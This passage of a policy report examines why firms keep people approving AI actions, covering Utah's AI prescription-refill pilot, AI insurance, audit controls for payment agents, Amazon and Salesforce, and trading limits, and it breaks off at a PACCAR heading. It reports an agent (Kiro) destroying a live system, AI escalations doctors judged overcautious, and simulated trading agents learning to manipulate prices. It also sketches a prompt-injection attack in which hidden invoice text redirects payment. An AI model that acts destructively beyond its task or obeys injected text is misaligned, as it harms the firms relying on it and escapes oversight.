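On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. They said the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires clinical judgment and that patients who renew without a proper assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

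The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials wrote that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. The board is only advisory and could not overrule them. The state's answer applies only to the first phase, but the board mainly objects to what happens when the doctor no longer checks first. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

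#### What the first results show

Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

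The 97% figure counts cases where either of two doctors agreed with the AI, so it makes the system look better than the 91% figure does. But the second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that many first reviewers were cautious. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation.

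These figures are well below the 99.2% agreement that Doctronic advertised in January. That number came from a study of 500 urgent-care visits and measured how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. Their main diagnoses matched in 81% of cases. The study did not test prescription renewals. Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, sets targets for how often doctors agree with the AI on renewing psychiatric drugs. The rate must be above 98% in the first phase and above 99% in the second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's first-review figure of 91% would fall well short of both targets.

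An insurer would learn fairly little from even a perfect first phase. If doctors found no harmful renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 harmful ones, and Doctronic expected tens of thousands of patients in its first year. Another 1,000 renewals without an error would lower the upper limit to about 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000.

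The system may also change as the evidence accumulates. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would spare patients some delay, but the earlier results would come from a more cautious system than the one the insurer was covering.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctors were still authorizing every request, so this result reflects the safety of the doctors and the AI together more than that of the AI alone. Outside testers had also found weaknesses that an attacker might exploit.

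Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to continue it. That month Utah expanded the program by approving three more pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

Doctronic does not qualify as a case for this report because its agreement with the state requires a doctor's review. The company proposed the phases itself but can't legally skip them. Its malpractice policy helped make greater autonomy possible, but seven months into the partnership a doctor still had to review insured renewals.

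### Claims data from driverless cars

Insurers know much more about driverless cars, where they can compare actual claims. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The cars generated nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

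In a study Waymo helped produce, its driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. There were only two injury claims, too few for a precise rate. Still, evidence like this can let an insurer charge less for a machine working alone than for a person. An insurer that covered a driverless fleet based on these figures would have no reason to ask for a human driver.

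The data are less useful for estimating the risk of a fault that affects the whole fleet. Millions of ordinary miles can show how often cars have separate accidents, but a bad software update might cause hundreds of crashes on its first day. Fleet operators can stop their cars, but an insurer whose clients use the same AI model in a thousand offices has no comparable way to stop all of them from using it.

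### Policies for AI agents

Insurers that sell cover for AI agents have no claims record of that size, so some rely on tests instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, links its cover to certification under AIUC-1, a standard it developed for agents. Certification includes tests in which outsiders try to make the agent misbehave, for example by producing false information or using its tools unsafely. Such tests could allow an agent more autonomy if they showed the insurer that the agent works safely without constant approval.

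Other insurers ask for less. Testudo planned its policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI, such as a customer service chatbot or a tool that automates internal tasks. According to Independent Agent, the policy covers financial losses that AI errors cause to third parties, as well as injuries, property damage and leaks of protected data, without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Without audits, the policy is easier to buy, but Testudo learns less about how closely clients supervise their agents.

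A policy that covers only third parties' losses would still leave a deployer with some of an agent's most obvious risks. If an agent sends $50,000 of its own company's money to the wrong account, the policy would not pay, because no third party has lost anything. The company would bear the whole loss, so it has good reason to make a person approve large payments, even with AI insurance.

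## Audit and approval rules in enterprise software

Companies required managers to approve large payments long before they had AI agents, and auditors check whether staff follow those rules. American audit rules require a company to have working controls and evidence that they work. A person's approval is one way to provide both, but the rules do not require it for each payment.

### What an auditor looks for

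Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires the management of a public company to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. The auditor follows a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

For payments, the auditor mainly wants to know whether:

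- management or the directors authorized the spending;
- different people or accounts started and approved the payment (separation of duties);
- anyone can change the payment software without approval and testing;
- the records show what happened in enough detail to check it.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) includes authorization and records in its definition of internal control. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) lists separation of duties and general IT controls, which cover software changes, among the key concepts. A small company with too few accounting staff to separate duties can use other controls, and the auditor then judges whether those are effective.

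An auditor often begins by following one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the employees. The auditor then tests the important controls by asking staff about them, watching staff work, inspecting documents or repeating the check. The auditing standard ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest evidence, and asking alone is never enough. An AI agent's explanation of why it paid an invoice would presumably count for no more than an employee's answer.

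If the controls leave a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go unnoticed, the company has a "material weakness", and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on its controls. The severity of a weakness does not depend on whether an error has occurred. A company whose agent paid 10,000 invoices correctly could still have a material weakness if nothing would have caught a large mistake. The audit cost (A in the review condition) therefore depends on the company's controls as well as the agent's accuracy.

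Auditors do not have to test controls whose failure could not cause a material error. So they may never examine an agent that orders office supplies for a large manufacturer, even if it wastes some money.

### One payment, handled three ways

Suppose a manufacturer receives a $48,000 invoice for pumps, and its policy requires a manager to approve any payment above $10,000. A clerk, a scripted software robot or an AI agent could process the invoice.

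| Step | Clerk | Scripted robot | AI agent | Why a person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the supplier's bank details | Types them in; a colleague confirms them | Copies them from a form; an employee confirms them | Finds them in an email; an employee confirms them | Company policy, to prevent fraud |
| Match the invoice to the order and delivery | Compares the documents | Compares fixed fields and stops at any difference | Interprets the documents and refers doubtful matches to an employee | Company policy, for exceptions only |
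| Approve the $48,000 | A manager approves | A manager approves | A manager approves | Company policy; the auditor may test whether staff follow it |
| Send and record the payment | A second employee sends it | Sends it after approval | Sends it after approval | Company policy, where a person does it at all |
| Change how the process works | Management changes the policy | A developer changes the script; someone else approves | A developer changes the model or its instructions; someone else approves | The auditor expects control over changes |

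In all three versions, the manager approves the payment because the company's own policy requires it. AS 2201 refers to spending "in accordance with authorizations of management and directors", which does not have to mean a separate authorization for every payment. Management could instead authorize the system in advance to pay any invoice up to $50,000 that matches an approved order and a confirmed delivery. The $48,000 would then go out without another approval.

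Until management changes the policy, however, the company must follow it. If the robot pays the $48,000 without the manager's approval, the control has not operated as designed. Under AS 2201, that is a deficiency even if the company owed the supplier the full amount. When an employee says that "the auditors require" a signature, the requirement may be a company policy that management can change.

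#### Why robots are easier to audit than agents

A software robot uses the same screens as an employee, clicking and typing by fixed rules. It doesn't learn or adapt, as COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) explains. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint project of five accounting, finance and auditing associations. Many companies use its 2013 framework to assess their controls.

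Audit rules can favor this kind of automation. Under AS 2201, an automated control is generally expected to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, if the general IT controls work. The auditor can test the script and then check that nobody has changed it. The company still needs separation of duties, but it must apply much of it to the software. The developer who writes the script should not be able to put it into service alone, and the robot should not have both the clerk's and the manager's access rights.

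An attended software robot runs on an employee's computer when the employee starts it, while an unattended one runs on a schedule with nobody present. Using an attended robot does not by itself show that a company is choosing to limit the robot's autonomy, because the employee may be there for another reason, such as talking to the customer whose file the robot is updating. To count as an example of restraint, the company would need to have run the same task unattended, put an employee back in charge and recorded why.

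An AI agent is harder to audit than a simple script because it may handle the same invoice differently each time. COSO advises companies to treat the output of generative AI as a claim that needs evidence. AS 2201 associates greater risk with controls that are complex or involve significant judgment, so auditors may consider an agent that interprets unusual invoices riskier than a simple script.

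Separation of duties may also protect a company less when agents do both jobs. Suppose one agent prepares a payment and another approves it from a separate account, but both run on the same model. If a fraudulent invoice contains hidden text instructing the model to use a new bank account, an attack called prompt injection, the attack may work on both agents. The second agent's approval would then add little protection.

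### What can replace a person's approval

COSO's guidance allows an agent to complete some transactions without a person. In one of its examples, an agent reconciles records and posts a match automatically only if its confidence is above a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. It sends everything else to an employee, with enough context to review it. Any change to the threshold must be approved by more than one party, logged, and followed by a check of samples.

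In this arrangement, people control the rule and the exceptions instead of approving every item. COSO also describes an accounting team at an unnamed company that used generative AI to record expected expenses automatically. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system missed the monthly expense, and staff found the error in a month-end comparison. The team added alerts for changed billing patterns and had a controller review the system's logic at each monthly close, but did not require the controller to approve every expense.

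COSO's distinction between relying and not relying on AI also makes a token approval less useful. If an AI system matches entries to documents and a manager approves the result after looking only at the AI's output, COSO counts the company as relying on the AI. The company then needs the same standard of evidence as for other financial controls, including a record of the model version and its instructions. If an employee repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and records the review, COSO does not count the company as relying on the AI, and the company may need less evidence about the system.

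Even when a manager approves the AI's output, the company must still show that the AI works. It can have employees repeat some of the work, or it can collect better evidence about the system. COSO lists several kinds of evidence that do not require a person to review each output, such as tests on known cases, comparisons between independent models, and continuous monitoring for unusual results.

#### What the audit firms accept

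The large audit firms' statements are compatible with this approach but do not specify how much evidence is enough. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to match the amount of human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use. It calls for "appropriate human oversight" where AI output could affect material amounts in the accounts. That could mean approving each large entry or supervising the process that produces such entries.

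Deloitte also tells management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be sufficient, which suggests there is no standard answer yet. It views COSO's guidance as building on the 2013 framework rather than as a prescriptive rulebook. AS 2201 is binding on auditors, but it predates AI agents, so applying it to agents takes some interpretation.

Many companies may be unable to produce the evidence. According to EY, many organizations can control the final output but cannot consistently document how the decision was made. Deloitte reports that only 21% of organizations have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. A company without a record of its agent's inputs, instructions and model version may find it easier to keep the manager's approval, backed by a real check of the documents, than to reconstruct what the agent did.

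The cost of evidence also depends on how often the system changes. Suppose a company pays 10,000 invoices a year and can have a person check each one for $2, or $20,000 in total. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 1% of invoices wrong, the company would need to find no errors in a random sample of about 299. At ten minutes per invoice and $150 an hour, testing the sample costs about $7,500. Leaving aside the cost of errors and of auditing the reviewers, automatic payment is cheaper if one test a year is enough.

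If the company changes the model or its instructions every quarter and tests a new sample each time, the cost rises to about $30,000, and human review becomes cheaper. These figures are invented, but they show how frequent improvements to an agent could lead a company to keep human review for longer. The company could avoid some of the cost by changing its payment agent less often or automating the tests.

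### Amazon's approval rules

Amazon added an approval step for software changes after a disruption involving an AI agent. A few months later the press reported a second such step, which Amazon has denied adding. Auditors want companies to control software changes, but Amazon's stated reasons are about keeping its systems running.

The earlier incident happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro act before a 13-hour interruption. Last Week in AWS reports that Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system, disabling a tool for tracking cloud costs in mainland China.

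Amazon blamed the interruption on an employee's misconfigured access rights and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to systems in live use. The company said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and wanted to improve security and resilience.

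The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. An agent has less autonomy if a colleague must approve its access to a live system each time. If the rule covers only employees' access, an agent might still make many changes without approval once an employee has given it access.

*Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that, after a series of outages at its online store in March 2026, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

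Internal documents obtained by CNBC show that Amazon planned some kind of extra check. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the store. The phrase could mean human approval, but it could equally mean automated tests or a slower release of new code. Treadwell also acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

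Audit rules alone would not have forced Amazon to choose human approval. COSO recommends independent validation of AI-related software changes, but the validation can be human or automated. Human approval may also become harder to do well. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, based on a survey of 628 organizations, concludes that the volume and speed of AI-generated code make manual review increasingly ineffective.

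### Salesforce's fixed rules

Salesforce, which sells business software, has limited what language models decide in its agents, though it hasn't necessarily given those decisions to people. In late 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce, its product for building agents, sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, as saying that "we all had more confidence" in the models a year earlier. Parulekar cited their randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions.

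According to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Salesforce considers that account oversimplified. The company says that language models work out what a user wants and fixed logic carries out critical actions. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) presents this division of work as a step forward for AI. If a customer asks to return a pair of shoes, for example, the model could identify the order from the customer's message. Ordinary code would then check whether the return is within the time limit and issue the refund.

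The language model has less discretion, but nobody at the shoe company has to approve that refund, so the system as a whole can still run without human review. It might even get more autonomy than before. Salesforce says that an agent will follow detailed written instructions 95% of the time, and that most companies would find a 5% failure rate unacceptable for something like order returns. At 10,000 returns a year, that would be 500 failures. If fixed code prevents most of them, the company has less reason to pay for a reviewer.

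Salesforce mainly cites reliability as its reason for recommending fixed workflows. It also mentions customers' need to comply with policies and regulations, which could include audit requirements, but it does not describe an auditor rejecting a working agent. Salesforce sells these workflows, so it benefits if customers conclude that a language model is not enough.

### Which cases count

| Test | AWS access rule | Amazon store's reported sign-off rule | Salesforce's fixed rules |
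|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with more autonomy | Unclear; the agent acted on a live system, but a disruption followed | Unclear | No; too many failures on critical tasks |
| Law allowed it | Apparently | Apparently | Depends on the customer's business |
| Company chose less | Yes for employees' access; unclear for agents | Disputed by Amazon | Less discretion for the model, but no added human approval |
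| Reason on record | Security and resilience | Outages | Unpredictable models |
| Result | Unclear | Unclear | Does not qualify |

None of these companies gave audit as its main reason, but that is weak evidence about how much audit matters elsewhere. Shoppers and reporters notice when Amazon's store stops working, whereas a company that makes a manager approve its agent's payments has little reason to announce it, and its discussions with its auditor usually stay private. A serious failure to control an AI agent could become public, because an auditor's report must identify a material weakness. But the report would not show that a company had kept the manager's approval to avoid such a finding.

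## Limits, kill switches and human decisions in trading

Trading algorithms place orders far faster than anyone could approve them, so trading firms let software send the orders while people choose the strategy, the amount of capital and the limits. American law requires some of those limits, and firms choose others. Several large banks and hedge funds, for example, reportedly do not let AI decide what to trade.

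### Why people approve the strategy but not each order

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to buy 500,000 shares of a company at about $40 each. A single order for $20 million of stock would push up the price, so an algorithm splits the purchase into 5,000 orders of 100 shares and spreads them over the day. If a trader spent five seconds approving each order, the approvals would take nearly seven hours, which is longer than the six-and-a-half-hour American trading day.

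The approvals would also cost more than they saved. If the trader costs $100 an hour and the price rises by an average of one cent per share while an order waits, each approval costs 14 cents in labor (c in the review condition) and $1 in delay (d). The trader would have to prevent an average of more than $1.14 of losses per order, which is unlikely when nearly all the orders are correct. For a firm that profits from price differences lasting a fraction of a second, the delay would eliminate the profit.

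Having the manager make the investment decision costs much less than having people approve each order. Three hours of work at $200 an hour comes to $600, or 12 cents for each of the 5,000 orders. A few hours' delay also matters little to an investor who plans to hold the shares for years, while a mistake at this stage, such as choosing the wrong company, affects the whole $20 million. The cost comparison that rules out human approval of single orders is therefore a reason to keep human approval of the strategy, even if no insurer, auditor or customer asks for it.

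### How a trading system stops

Since nobody checks each order, trading firms use software to check them. A typical set of pre-trade limits works like this:

1. Before trading starts, risk staff set maximum amounts, such as the largest single order and the most capital that one strategy may use.
2. The algorithm creates an order. Before the order leaves the firm, separate software compares it with the limits and looks for obvious mistakes, such as a duplicate or a price far from the market.
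3. The software sends on an order that passes and rejects one that fails.
4. If the strategy reaches its total limit, the software blocks further orders until a person raises the limit or restarts the strategy.

A person supervises the algorithm (on the loop) until the strategy reaches its limit, after which the algorithm needs the person's approval to continue (in the loop). A firm can therefore adjust the algorithm's autonomy by changing the limit.

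A kill switch stops the algorithm before it reaches a limit, or when the limits have failed. It blocks new orders and usually cancels those still waiting at an exchange. A person or a monitoring program can trigger it. It cannot undo completed trades, so someone still has to decide whether to keep or sell what the algorithm has bought.

Automatic limits matter because people take time to notice a fault. An algorithm that wrongly bought $10 million of shares a minute would reach a $2 million limit after 12 seconds. If a person had to stop it instead and needed five minutes to find the kill switch, the firm would be left with $50 million of unwanted shares. In the review condition, a limit lowers L, the loss from each error, and so reduces the value of having a person approve orders.

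Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. American exchanges halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. If it reaches 20%, they halt trading for the rest of the day. They also pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too far too quickly. Because price moves trigger these halts, they may not stop a firm from losing large sums on trades that barely move the market.

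### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm in New Jersey, shows what can happen when an algorithm has no working limit. On the morning of August 1, 2012, its order router, SMARS, sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 small orders from retail customers. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to a later order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator.

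A router like SMARS takes a customer's order, sends smaller orders to exchanges and stops once it has bought or sold enough. That morning, some customers' orders were eligible for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, these orders triggered a coding defect that prevented the router from detecting when it had filled an order, so it kept trading.

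Knight traded more than 397 million shares, took on several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. The router made roughly 1,500 trades a second. One person spending two seconds on each trade would have needed more than a year of full-time work to approve them all.

Knight had a chance to prevent the losses before the market opened. Advisor.ca reports that an internal system sent 97 automated emails to a group of employees that morning, naming the router and identifying an error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The employees were nominally on the loop because they could have intervened, but they did not know they needed to.

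Knight also had a tool for monitoring risk, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. As a result, orders did not stop automatically when the firm exceeded its capital thresholds, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Once employees noticed the problem, they tried to repair the router while it continued to trade. Technicians had earlier failed to install new code on one of the router's eight servers. During the incident, staff removed that code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault and increased the losses. Switching the router off first would have stopped the losses even if no one understood the cause.

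Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges from the SEC (2013), which described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times the penalty. A firm that trades with its own money already bears most of the cost of a faulty algorithm, so it has a strong reason to set limits even without the threat of a fine.

That reason weakens when a loss could exceed everything the firm owns. The Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that Knight's losses nearly bankrupted it. If it had failed, some of the cost could have fallen on its lenders and trading partners. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and it helps explain why the law does not leave limits entirely to the firms.

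### What the market access rule requires

The SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010 and it took effect in 2011, so it already applied to Knight. It covers broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves) with direct access to an exchange or other trading venue. These firms must establish, document and maintain controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. According to a summary on Mondaq, the controls must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit and capital thresholds.

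Rule 15c3-5 does not require a person to approve each order. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note on the case, recommends controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Software can trigger such a halt without waiting for an employee to read an email.

| Control | What the law settles | What the firm can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders | The firm must guard against erroneous and duplicate orders | Stricter checks than the rule requires |
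| Credit and capital limits | The firm must set thresholds in advance | The amounts, as long as the controls are reasonable |
| Kill switch | The firm's controls must be adequate for its risks | Who or what triggers it, and how early |
| Approval of single orders | No general requirement | Whether a trader must approve unusually large orders |
| Choice of strategy | No general requirement for a person to choose each trade | Whether a person or an AI system decides what to buy |
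| Exchange halts | Exchanges stop trading under their own rules | Nothing; all firms must stop |

The law requires broker-dealers to put capital limits on their algorithms, so having a limit does not count as choosing less autonomy. A firm does make that choice if it sets the limit at $5 million when it could reasonably set it at $50 million. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a firm has done this, because firms have little reason to publish their limits and the law's "reasonably designed" standard does not specify an amount.

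The last choice, whether to let AI decide what to buy, matters most for AI agents. Ordinary trading algorithms work within a strategy that people have selected and tested. An agent could read the news, form a view on a company, decide to buy its shares and use an ordinary algorithm to place the orders. The existing limits would cap the size of its mistakes, but no person would have judged whether the purchase made sense.

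### How many British firms let agents act

The most useful figures on agents in finance come from the fourth survey of AI by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, had 196 respondents, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents.

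DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results for those 105 firms:

| What the firm reported | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Has deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Uses agents to support decisions | 80% |
| Has agents that carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Has agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Has agents with broad autonomy and limited real-time human involvement | 2% |
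| Uses agents for automated messages to customers | 16%, or 34% including planned use |
| Uses agents to execute trades, or expects to within a year | At most 9% |

The 2% is about two firms, and the 9% is about nine. The share was also at most 9% for initiating payments and for approving outcomes for customers. Firms could report more than one kind of agent, so a bank might let one agent reset passwords under fixed rules and require approval for another that changes customers' records.

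The low figure for trading is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because many of the respondents may do little trading. A home insurer that does not expect an agent to trade shares has not held the agent back. To measure restraint, the survey would have to count only the firms that trade and ask whether each had a working agent that it kept from trading.

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents and also reported 2% for full autonomy, but as a share of all AI use cases. The new figure is a share of firms and covers only agents, so the matching percentages are not evidence that autonomy has stayed the same since 2024.

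The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose 100 firms each have ten uses of AI, and 20 of those 1,000 uses are fully autonomous. The share of use cases is 2%. The share of firms with an autonomous system is 20% if each of the 20 uses belongs to a different firm, but only 2% if two firms have ten each. The 2024 survey also covered older kinds of AI, such as statistical models that score loan applications, which would not count as agents.

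Definitions also explain much of the difference between surveys. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. So about 58% of all the firms had agents with some autonomy, which sounds far from the British 2%.

But the British survey gives a similar result if autonomy includes acting within predefined rules. At least 46% of its firms had agents that could carry out actions, and the share could be as high as 70% if the other two groups are added and no firm belonged to more than one group. The American-based alliance's figure of 58% falls within that range. Most financial firms in both surveys seem comfortable with an agent that acts within narrow rules, and very few British firms have gone much further.

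### Why banks and funds keep the trading decision

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Financial Times report of November 13.

Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that the three funds are using more AI in investment research and operations. An AI system might read a thousand company reports and recommend ten shares, and a portfolio manager would then decide which to buy. In *Agents of change*, a 2026 speech, senior Bank of England official Sarah Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

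The four firms' policies do not clearly pass the tests for a real choice, although they look like deliberate restraint. No published trial shows that any of the firms had an agent that traded well enough alone. The Chinese article gives no reasons from the firms, only the worries of regulators and researchers, which may or may not be what persuaded the firms.

The scope of such a policy is also hard to define. Quantitative funds have long used statistical models to choose which shares to buy, and a person may not review each purchase. If a fund calls that model an algorithm and a newer one AI, it could prohibit AI from deciding trades and still let a machine choose most of them. The policy has more effect at a bank where a trader currently makes the decision.

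St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. For example, an agent that misunderstood its goal might keep adding to a losing position, as a rogue human trader might, and the bank would bear the loss.

Relationships matter most in trades that do not go through a public exchange. An investor who wants to sell a large block of bonds may call a dealer who knows which funds might buy it and will keep the plan quiet. If clients refused to deal with an agent that could do the job equally well, the bank would lose revenue, which is R in the review condition. If the agent could not find a buyer, the problem would be its ability. Traders also have an interest in believing that their clients need them.

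#### Explaining a loss to investors

Investors can restrain a fund more directly by withdrawing their money. Martin Lueck, a veteran manager of computer-driven funds, argued in Hedgeweek in April 2026 that fund managers cannot explain opaque models to their investors. A manager who says only that the fund sold because of the model's output may have trouble keeping clients after a bad quarter.

A fund could lose a lot of money if investors leave because they do not understand its model. If a fund manages $1 billion and charges 1% a year, losing investors with $200 million would reduce its fees by $2 million a year. This cost is part of R, so a more accurate model would not remove it.

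But adding a person would not necessarily satisfy these investors. A portfolio manager who approves an opaque model's recommendations without understanding them still cannot explain a loss. The fund might satisfy investors better with a simpler model that runs by itself, because a rule such as "buy shares that have risen for six months and sell those that have fallen" is easy to explain. Lueck's argument therefore supports limiting which models a fund uses more than it supports limiting their autonomy.

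Many financial firms also have difficulty understanding the software they buy. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material. According to the article on the banks' policies, only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A bank that cannot explain a supplier's model to its risk committee has good reason not to let the model trade, whatever its investors think.

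### What British regulators would allow

British regulators have not required a person to approve every action by an AI agent, but they have not clearly accepted full autonomy either. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, says full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with the current rules or with what British society wants. It looks for a way to let firms and consumers delegate more while controlling the risks, and proposes giving the FCA its own AI tools to watch for problems across the market.

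In November 2026 the FCA followed this with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents. The Mills Review concerns products for ordinary customers, so the doubts it raises do not directly apply to a bank that trades with its own capital. On the legal test, a fully autonomous trading agent in Britain is best graded "unclear".

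In her speech, which covers trading as well as payments, Breeden said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. Trading firms have already had to accept that people cannot approve every action of ordinary algorithms, since no one could have approved each of Knight's 4 million trades.

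### When every firm stays within its limits

A firm's own controls cannot stop a problem that many firms cause together. For example, 50 firms might use similar agents, each allowed to sell up to $20 million of a bond before someone must approve more. If a false report led all 50 agents to sell up to their limits at once, they would sell $1 billion of the bond and the price would collapse, even though no agent had exceeded its limit.

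According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that increasingly autonomous systems could make prices more volatile and put pressure on liquidity, the ease with which investors can sell without a large fall in price. The committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across different institutions.

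Agents might also manipulate prices without any false report. The article on the banks' policies describes simulations from the Wharton School in which AI programs traded with one another. Without communicating, they could gradually come to manipulate prices by responding repeatedly to each other's moves. The simulations show that this is possible, but a real market has many more participants, and some of them would profit by trading against a manipulated price.

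If a false report triggers sales, human approval at each firm might make them smaller and slower, since some traders would doubt the report or wait for confirmation. That benefit shrinks if every trader relies on the same AI model, a risk similar to the shared software faults that worry insurers.

An individual firm also has little reason to be that cautious. If its agent sells early, the firm may avoid a loss, while other investors bear most of the cost of the falling price. The firm's L does not include that harm. A firm that waited for human approval could sell last, at the worst price, so competition pushes each firm toward more autonomy than would be best for the market.

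Breeden said the Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements were experimenting with simulations to learn which features of agents lead them to herd. She also raised the possibility of controls, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

A market-wide kill switch would be harder to use well than one firm's. Knight's customers could have sent their orders to another broker if the firm had shut down its router by mistake, but if a regulator mistakenly stopped every agent in a market, an investor who needed cash that afternoon might find few buyers. The regulator would also need to know which orders came from agents, and might have only minutes to decide whether a sudden fall came from faulty models or from bad news that justified it.

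## Partners, professions and customers who refuse full autonomy

An organization may have a working system, legal permission to use it and enough money to pay for accidents, but still depend on someone who does not want the system to run without a person. Even without a law or lawsuit, suppliers can withhold parts, professional groups can refuse to cooperate and customers can take their business elsewhere, just as investors who want explanations can take their money out of a fund.

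This kind of refusal counts as lost revenue (R) in the review condition, and better technology alone does not reduce that loss. A deployer can try to persuade the other party, pay for a person to satisfy them, or find a replacement. When PACCAR refused, Aurora first paid for a person and later found another truck.

### PACCAR's request to Aurora

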